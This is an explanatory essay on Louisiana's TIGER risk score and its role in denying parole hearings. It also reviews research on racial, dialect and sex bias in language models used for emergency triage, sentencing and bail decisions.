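Calvin Alexander was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had done what the parole board asked of him: he had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before his hearing in September 2024, prison officials wrote to tell him he was no longer eligible because TIGER rated him a moderate risk. Decades earlier he had broken the terms of his parole by drinking and staying out after curfew, and parole violations count heavily in the score.

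Alonzo Allen had the same rating and a similar criminal history when he went before the board in 2021. He was serving 40 years for carrying a gun and drug offences, and his parole had been revoked twice. In prison, officers had written him up for contraband that included a pencil sharpener and $2 worth of sugar. But his warden praised his work to overcome his addictions, and a board member asked whether the score might be wrong. The panel voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he was sober, was driving a truck full time and had not violated his parole.

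Allen's success does not prove that his TIGER rating was wrong, because even if 40 of every 100 people with that rating returned to prison, the other 60 would not. The law took away the parole board's chance to work out which group a prisoner belonged to.

How well the board did this is harder to judge. About 23 per cent of the people it released returned to custody within five years, while the rate for everyone released was nearly twice as high, according to the Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). But the board chose people who already looked safer, and a score could have identified many of them. A better test would compare the moderate-risk prisoners whom the board paroled with those it turned down. The state does not seem to have published those figures, and the studies of judges who overrode scores are a reason not to assume they would favour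 the board.

### How much of the fall came from the score

The corrections department told ProPublica that about 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, though some of them were ineligible for parole anyway. Between 1 August and 13 December 2024, officials cancelled at least 70 hearings because of the score. Paroles fell from an average of 32 a month in 2023 to six a month after the law took effect.

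Paroles had fallen by 26 a month, and the score cannot account for all of that fall. Seventy cancelled hearings in four and a half months is about 16 a month. Those hearings might have produced eight paroles a month at the board's previous approval rate of about half, or four at the new board's rate of about a quarter. The estimate leaves out people whose ratings kept them from getting a hearing date at all, so the true effect could be larger. But moderate-risk prisoners may also have had worse chances than average, since some board members had already refused to parole any of them.

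The timing also suggests other causes. The board granted 71 paroles in 2024. If it granted about 30 of them after the law took effect, at six a month, then it granted about 40 in the first seven months. It held no hearings until 20 March because new members were in training, so it granted roughly nine paroles a month from then until the law took effect. On these figures, most of the drop from 32 a month happened before the score could bar anyone.

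Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024 and appointed five of the board's seven members. ProPublica compared the two years before his inauguration with his first two years in office:

| | Two years before | First two years under Landry |
|---|---|---|
| Parole hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| Prisoners paroled | 858 | 185 |
| Share of hearings ending in parole | 48% | 26% |

If the board had kept approving 48 per cent of cases, 714 hearings would have led to about 343 paroles, not 185. The score cannot explain this part of the fall, because the people it excluded did not get hearings. The new members and the unanimity rule are more likely causes. In July 2025, for example, one vote against parole kept Tyrone Charles in prison, 30 years after a court sentenced him for armed robbery.

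The number of hearings fell for several reasons besides the score. Prisoners now need three years without a serious disciplinary offence instead of one, and many who are refused must wait longer to try again. Francis Abbott, the board's executive director, says that a 2017 reform had made many people eligible for parole and that most of them had already left. Paroles recovered slightly to 114 in 2025, or between nine and ten a month.

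### The case for the law

McMath told a Senate committee in February 2024 that unrealistic applications were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved release, and that he wanted the system to "run more efficiently and effectively". ProPublica replied that the board heard 40 per cent fewer cases in 2023 than in 2016. That drop does not disprove his claim, because a board can hear fewer cases and still have a long queue. The approval rate is better evidence against it. About half of the people who got a hearing before Landry took office were paroled, so many of their applications were realistic.

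Landry argued that early release insulted victims and returned dangerous people to the streets. The board's chair, Sheryl Ranatza, said his changes would improve public safety, and the board's latest report describes them as the will of Louisiana's citizens. According to the report, the share of prisoners convicted of violent offences rose from about 43 per cent in 2012 to more than 55 per cent in 2025. But TIGER may be a poor way to deal with that change. It excluded Alexander, who was in prison for drugs, and Nordyke said that when its developers examined past releases, none of the people convicted of second-degree murder had returned to prison.

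Many of the people barred from parole by their scores will still get out early, though the law delays their release. Louisiana also shortens sentences for good behaviour, and the parole board cannot refuse those releases. In 2025 the board began reviewing barred prisoners who were due for this kind of release, so that it could set suitable conditions for their supervision.

A stronger defence would be that a fixed rule treats prisoners more consistently than a board does. Two of Landry's appointees voted for parole in about 21 per cent of cases, while Ranatza did so nearly twice as often, so a prisoner's chances depended partly on who was on the panel. But low-risk prisoners still face that inconsistency under the law, and because the panel's vote must be unanimous, its strictest member can block parole alone.

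### Is TIGER biased against Black prisoners?

No study appears to have measured whether TIGER rates Black and white prisoners differently or predicts less accurately for one group. The charge of racial bias is based on the score's inputs. Megan Stevenson, who studied Kentucky's bail law, told ProPublica that people from poor communities have had fewer chances to build a work history. She added that counting drug convictions is likely to hurt Black prisoners more, because police patrol their neighbourhoods more heavily.

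These are good reasons to suspect bias, but they do not show how large it is. That depends on how many points each input carries, how well it predicts reoffending in each group, and what outcome the score was trained to predict. Louisiana usually counts any return to prison within five years as recidivism, including returns for breaking the terms of release. If TIGER was trained on that measure, any racial difference in how strictly parole officers enforce the rules would affect the score.

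The law would mainly affect Black prisoners even if TIGER rated the same share of each race moderate or high risk. Black people make up nearly two-thirds of the state's prisoners, so more than 8,000 of the 13,000 people with those ratings would be Black.

### What courts have required of scores

The leading American case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because the formula was secret, and that he was being judged by what other people had done.

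He lost, partly because he could check the answers that went into the score and partly because the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But the court ruled that judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. They may consider it when deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, as long as it is not the determining factor. Reports containing COMPAS scores must also include warnings that the formula is secret, that scores describe groups and not individuals, that the tool has not been tested in Wisconsin, and that there is evidence it may rate minority offenders too high. Judges who read these warnings still cannot tell how much to discount a particular score.

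Under Louisiana's rule, a moderate rating is enough to keep someone in prison, which conflicts with the central idea in *Loomis*. But that ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts and concerns sentencing, where defendants have stronger rights than prisoners seeking parole. The US Supreme Court held in 1979 that the Constitution gives prisoners no right to parole.

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences for murder and attempted murder, challenged five tools that Canada's prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. He said nobody had shown that they worked for Indigenous prisoners. Canada's Supreme Court agreed that the service had broken a law requiring it to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners accurate. The service had known about the concern since 2000 but kept using the tools without doing research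 to resolve it.

The court did not find that the tools were biased or order the service to stop using them, and it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. The ruling matters because it made the prison service responsible for checking the tools. Ewert did not have to prove that his own scores were wrong, which a prisoner could hardly do without access to other people's records. A prisoner in Louisiana might try a similar argument based on the word "validated" in the 2024 law, although the law does not specify who must validate the tool, how recently, or for which groups.

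### Challenges to the Louisiana law

The law was still in force in late 2026. No court appears to have ruled on the low-risk requirement, and no lawsuit challenging it seems to have been reported.

Several legal scholars think Louisiana's use of the TIGER score to deny parole hearings may violate the Constitution's ban on *ex post facto* laws, which increase the punishment for a crime after someone has committed it. Sonja Starr, a critic of sentencing scores, told ProPublica that the chance of parole has traditionally been part of a sentence. On that view, taking the chance away because of a score that prisoners cannot improve makes their sentences harsher.

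Recent case law makes such a challenge difficult. Reingold and Thomas (2018) write that courts used to strike down even modest parole changes if they applied to existing prisoners, but reversed direction after two US Supreme Court decisions in 1995 and 2000. In 2013 the federal appeals court that covers Louisiana upheld rules that let the state's pardon board refuse a hearing to a prisoner seeking a shorter sentence, according to Clarke's *Fifth Circuit Holds Louisiana Commutation Changes Not Ex Post Facto*.

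The 1995 and 2000 decisions concerned longer waits between parole hearings, whereas Louisiana has ruled out parole altogether for people like Alexander. The state could argue that parole was always at the board's discretion and that a moderate rating already hurt a prisoner's chances. The best evidence against that argument would be the number of moderate-risk prisoners the board released before August 2024. If it released many, as it did Allen, the law has probably lengthened the time that others will serve.

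For now, a prisoner with a moderate rating can ask for a commutation, which shortens the sentence itself. A commutation requires four votes from the pardon board and the governor's approval. The board expects more commutation requests as the parole restrictions take full effect.

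## Language models asked to assess patients and defendants

Louisiana's TIGER score uses a fixed list of facts, so it ignores anything a prisoner has done to reform. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can process a whole case file, including a warden's praise or a nurse's notes, and answer questions about it in ordinary language. But the file may also contain names, dialect and other signs of a person's race or class. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reports that hospitals are piloting language models to help with triage, the sorting of emergency patients by urgency. Researchers have tested such models for bias on real records and invented cases. In the experiments described below, nobody used the models' answers to treat a patient or sentence a defendant.

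### A model with no chosen label

Developers train a language model to predict the next word in a vast collection of general text, then usually adjust it using people's ratings of its answers. They don't train it to predict one chosen outcome, such as arrests or medical costs, so an auditor cannot look for bias by comparing that outcome with the one that matters, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. The model's associations between types of people and outcomes could come from anything in the text, including textbooks, news reports and jokes.

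A language model's answers can also depend on how someone tells the facts. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) had a model retell each case from 1,000 medical exam questions in a clinician's voice and in two patients' voices, one preoccupied with money and work, the other with family and tradition. Twelve models that anyone can download then chose a diagnosis or treatment. They were wrong 36.5 per cent of the time with the clinical version and 46.2 per cent with the patients' versions. In one dementia case, most models answered correctly when the clinician reported no hallucinations, but most chose a disease known for causing hallucinations when the patient said "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there".

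Telling the models to ignore the patient's way of speaking removed only 14 per cent of the gap. Having them first rewrite the account as a clinical note halved the gap, though the rewriting sometimes added invented details. The patients' versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones, but length did not explain the errors. But the researchers had generated the versions with different settings, so they could not attribute the whole effect to the patient's voice.

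In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models play jurors in US criminal cases and found that the ideology a model was told to adopt strongly affected how severe its verdict was.

### Changing only the patient's background

The standard test for bias is to give a model a case, change only the person's stated group, and compare the answers. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York published the largest such test of emergency care in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations, according to Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025). Half of the cases were real and half synthetic, as Young and Matthews note.

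The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations when the patient was labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often as clinically indicated. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients labelled high-income, and often recommended basic tests or none for those labelled low- or middle-income.

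Homelessness can matter medically, but the researchers found that clinical reasoning and guidelines did not justify differences this large. Unlike the care-management score, which had directed help away from Black patients, these models often recommended more treatment for them, which can also injure patients if it includes unnecessary invasive procedures.

The figure of six to seven times is hard to interpret without a starting rate. If one patient in 100 needed a mental health assessment, the models would have recommended it for six or seven, and if ten needed one, for more than 60. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* says the models "occasionally" changed their decisions and calls the study a snapshot. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that prompting reduced the bias in 67 per cent of cases for one model, GPT-4o.

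### Is the model biased or just inconsistent?

Young and Matthews tested five newer or smaller models on records of adults who had visited a Boston emergency department between 2011 and 2019. The records had no names, so the researchers invented them. They made 9,346 pairs that differed only in the patient's sex and first name, and asked for an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Their published rates imply roughly these results for every 1,000 pairs:

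| Model | Pairs with different levels | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 117 | 67 | 50 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 438 | 210 | 228 |

Nemotron changed its answer far more often than Gemini, but its changes almost cancelled out, while Gemini's put women at a disadvantage overall, by about 17 pairs in 1,000. DeepSeek V3.1 had the clearest bias, rating the woman less urgent about twice as often as the man. The other two models, from OpenAI and Mistral, showed almost no overall preference for either sex. Instability is a different fault from bias against women, but it still makes a model a poor choice for triage, because a patient's place in the queue should not depend on their first name.

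DeepSeek's ratings were almost equally well calibrated against later hospital admissions for men and women, so an auditor who checked only calibration would have missed the model's bias.

Removing names, ages and sex from the records cut Gemini's rate of changed answers from 11.7 to 0.5 per cent, about the same rate as when the researchers asked the same question twice. Its agreement with the human triage ratings fell only slightly. The drop in changed answers is encouraging but was close to guaranteed, because removing those details makes the two versions of a record nearly identical. Real records of men and women also differ in other ways, such as the medicines they list, and a model could use these differences as proxies for sex.

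In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on 352 real emergency visits by children. They added one fact at a time, such as the family's need for an interpreter or lack of insurance, and told the models to ignore such facts. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its urgency rating in 16 per cent of the comparisons. After the researchers trained it further on triage cases, the rate fell to 5 per cent. Larger models and models trained on medical text were not reliably more consistent.

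Nurses had assigned urgency ratings to most of the cases used in the extra training, and these ratings served as something close to a label. Aljohani and colleagues cite studies in which such ratings differed by race, language and insurance. The retrained model could therefore reproduce nurses' habits in how it weighs symptoms even if adding a line about insurance did not change its output, so a test that changes one fact at a time would not reveal the problem.

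Other studies also find that results vary by model and task. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a test of three Chinese models, found that one, Qwen, recommended more transfers for uninsured patients but less pain medication for women. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) found that language models handled missing triage data better than older machine-learning methods but had biases involving combinations of sex and race.

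### African American English in hypothetical trials

A model can also respond to race when nobody mentions it. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from linguistics in which listeners judge the same message in two dialects. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English and their translations into standard American English. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects, since people who speak differently may talk about different things.

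The researchers invented trials in which a tweet was the only evidence about the defendant, and compared the probabilities that the models assigned to different verdicts. The models favoured conviction in 68.7 per cent of tests when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English. For a defendant already guilty of first-degree murder, they favoured death over life imprisonment in 27.7 per cent of tests with African American English and 22.8 per cent with standard English. These results show that dialect alone could change the models' choice, but they do not predict real sentences, because no court would decide a case this way.

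When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, it produced words such as "brilliant" and "passionate", but its strongest associations with tweets in African American English included "suspicious" and "aggressive". They suggest that developers had removed open racism through data filtering and human feedback, but had not looked for prejudice about dialect. Larger models showed less open prejudice but more prejudice about dialect.

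The models in that study are now old, but later ones have the same problem. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and aggression. The models rated African American English worse, and the gap grew when both versions of a tweet appeared together. This matters for any system that ranks people against each other. Naming the dialect widened the gap further, which the researchers describe as contrary to Hofmann's finding. However, Hofmann and colleagues had asked about African Americans in general, while Kondapally and colleagues labeled individual tweets.

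Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found that ten open models associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with worse tenants, neighbours and roommates. But the models favoured standard Nigerian English over standard American English when judging tenants, so they did not penalise everything that sounded foreign or Black. The study concerned housing, not patients or defendants, and it measured the probabilities the models assigned to words, not the decisions they would give a landlord.

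### Why a test can miss bias

Many tests signal race with a name, which may be too weak a signal. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared names, dialect, earlier conversations and direct statements of race. They asked three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, questions such as whether to see a doctor about weight loss or whether an employer was breaking the law.

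When names signaled race, the average difference in advice between Black and white users was small or absent. Dialect and stated race often produced a difference, but not always in the same direction. The researchers tested three models on health, legal and salary advice, and in eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two signals of race gave opposite results. An auditor who used only one signal would have gotten a different result from the majority of signals about a third of the time.

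One explanation is that the models often did not connect the signals with race. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified users with typically Black names as Black in only 9 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the list of names. But a model can answer users of a dialect differently without making that connection. Another model, OLMo 2, never guessed that users writing in African American English were Black, but the dialect changed its answers more than those of the other models.

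Finding no bias across names is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't show that a model is unbiased toward patients who speak or write differently. The questions also came from people seeking advice for themselves, not from a hospital or court making decisions about someone else. OpenAI has released newer models since GPT-5.2, which would need their own tests.

### Sentencing and bail

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on sentencing, using 1,100 real Chinese court documents. The researchers changed details such as the defendant's sex or ethnicity, or whether the court had broadcast the trial, and asked each model for a sentence. All the models showed some kind of unfairness, and neither a model's size nor its release date made a significant difference. The models that came closer to the judges' actual sentences tended to be more biased. They may have learned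 the judges' biases along with their sentencing habits, but a comparison of 16 models cannot establish that.

*Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* studied six models and found that, on average, they recommended longer sentences for heterosexual defendants than for LGBTQ defendants, the opposite of the bias one might expect. The gap appeared mainly in cases where sexual orientation was prominent in the story.

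Few of these experiments compare the models with people. An exception is *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, which gave two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, to 123 retired judges and to versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges'. Using a model would make sentences depend less on which judge hears a case, but if many courts used the same model, they would all repeat its mistakes.

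It is also unclear whether a language model's general knowledge helps it predict reoffending. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) used data on real defendants assigned to different judges. A conventional statistical model first predicted reoffending from the recorded facts, and adding the language model's predictions did not explain any more of the variation in reoffending.

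Researchers have also used language models to predict bail outcomes in India, as *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) reports. Predicting whether a judge will grant bail is different from predicting whether a released defendant will return to court. A model that predicted every bail decision correctly would also reproduce every mistake the judges made.

### Do written reasons help?

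Unlike most risk scores, a language model can write out reasons for its answer, and a doctor or lawyer can object to them. This helps when the bias is obvious in those reasons. For example, *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (2025) reproduces reasoning in which a model treats being a young African-American man as a sign of higher risk, which a defence lawyer would notice.

A second model, which the researchers trained to score such reasoning for fairness, was less reliable. In one example, it rated reasoning that relied heavily on group membership as fairer than reasoning that mentioned a group but did not use it. The model that labelled the training examples also often failed to flag invented, stereotyped details about a person.

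A model's stated reasons are less useful if they omit what affected its answer. Singh and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues in which details could steer a model's answer without appearing in its written reasoning. In Singh and colleagues' own experiment, step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy but reduced the gap between clinical and patient voices only from 9.8 to 9.0 percentage points. In the Boston triage test, it lowered all five models' agreement with the human ratings and made four of them change their answers more often when the patient's sex changed.

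A language model's explanation can also sound plausible but be wrong for the people it is about. The researchers who tried to improve predictions of reoffending asked their model for one-sentence explanations, which apparently relied on defendants' earlier offences. Other research links earlier offences to reoffending, but in this study's data they did not predict it. A judge who knew the other research might find such an explanation convincing because it fits those findings.

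Judges and doctors often fail to correct a wrong score that comes without an explanation. A language model's fluent explanation could make them trust the score more, or it could give them reasoning to check. An experiment could test which happens by giving doctors the same mix of right and wrong recommendations with and without written reasons. If the reasons helped, doctors would reject more of the wrong recommendations without also rejecting more of the right ones.

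Rerunning a case with one fact changed is a more direct check on a language model than reading the reasons it gives. Glenn Rodríguez could not prove that a mistake on his COMPAS form had changed his score. If the parole board had used a language model, a lawyer could have corrected the mistake and compared the answers, running both the original and corrected forms several times to allow for chance variation. But the lawyer would have needed the board's exact instructions and the same version of the model.
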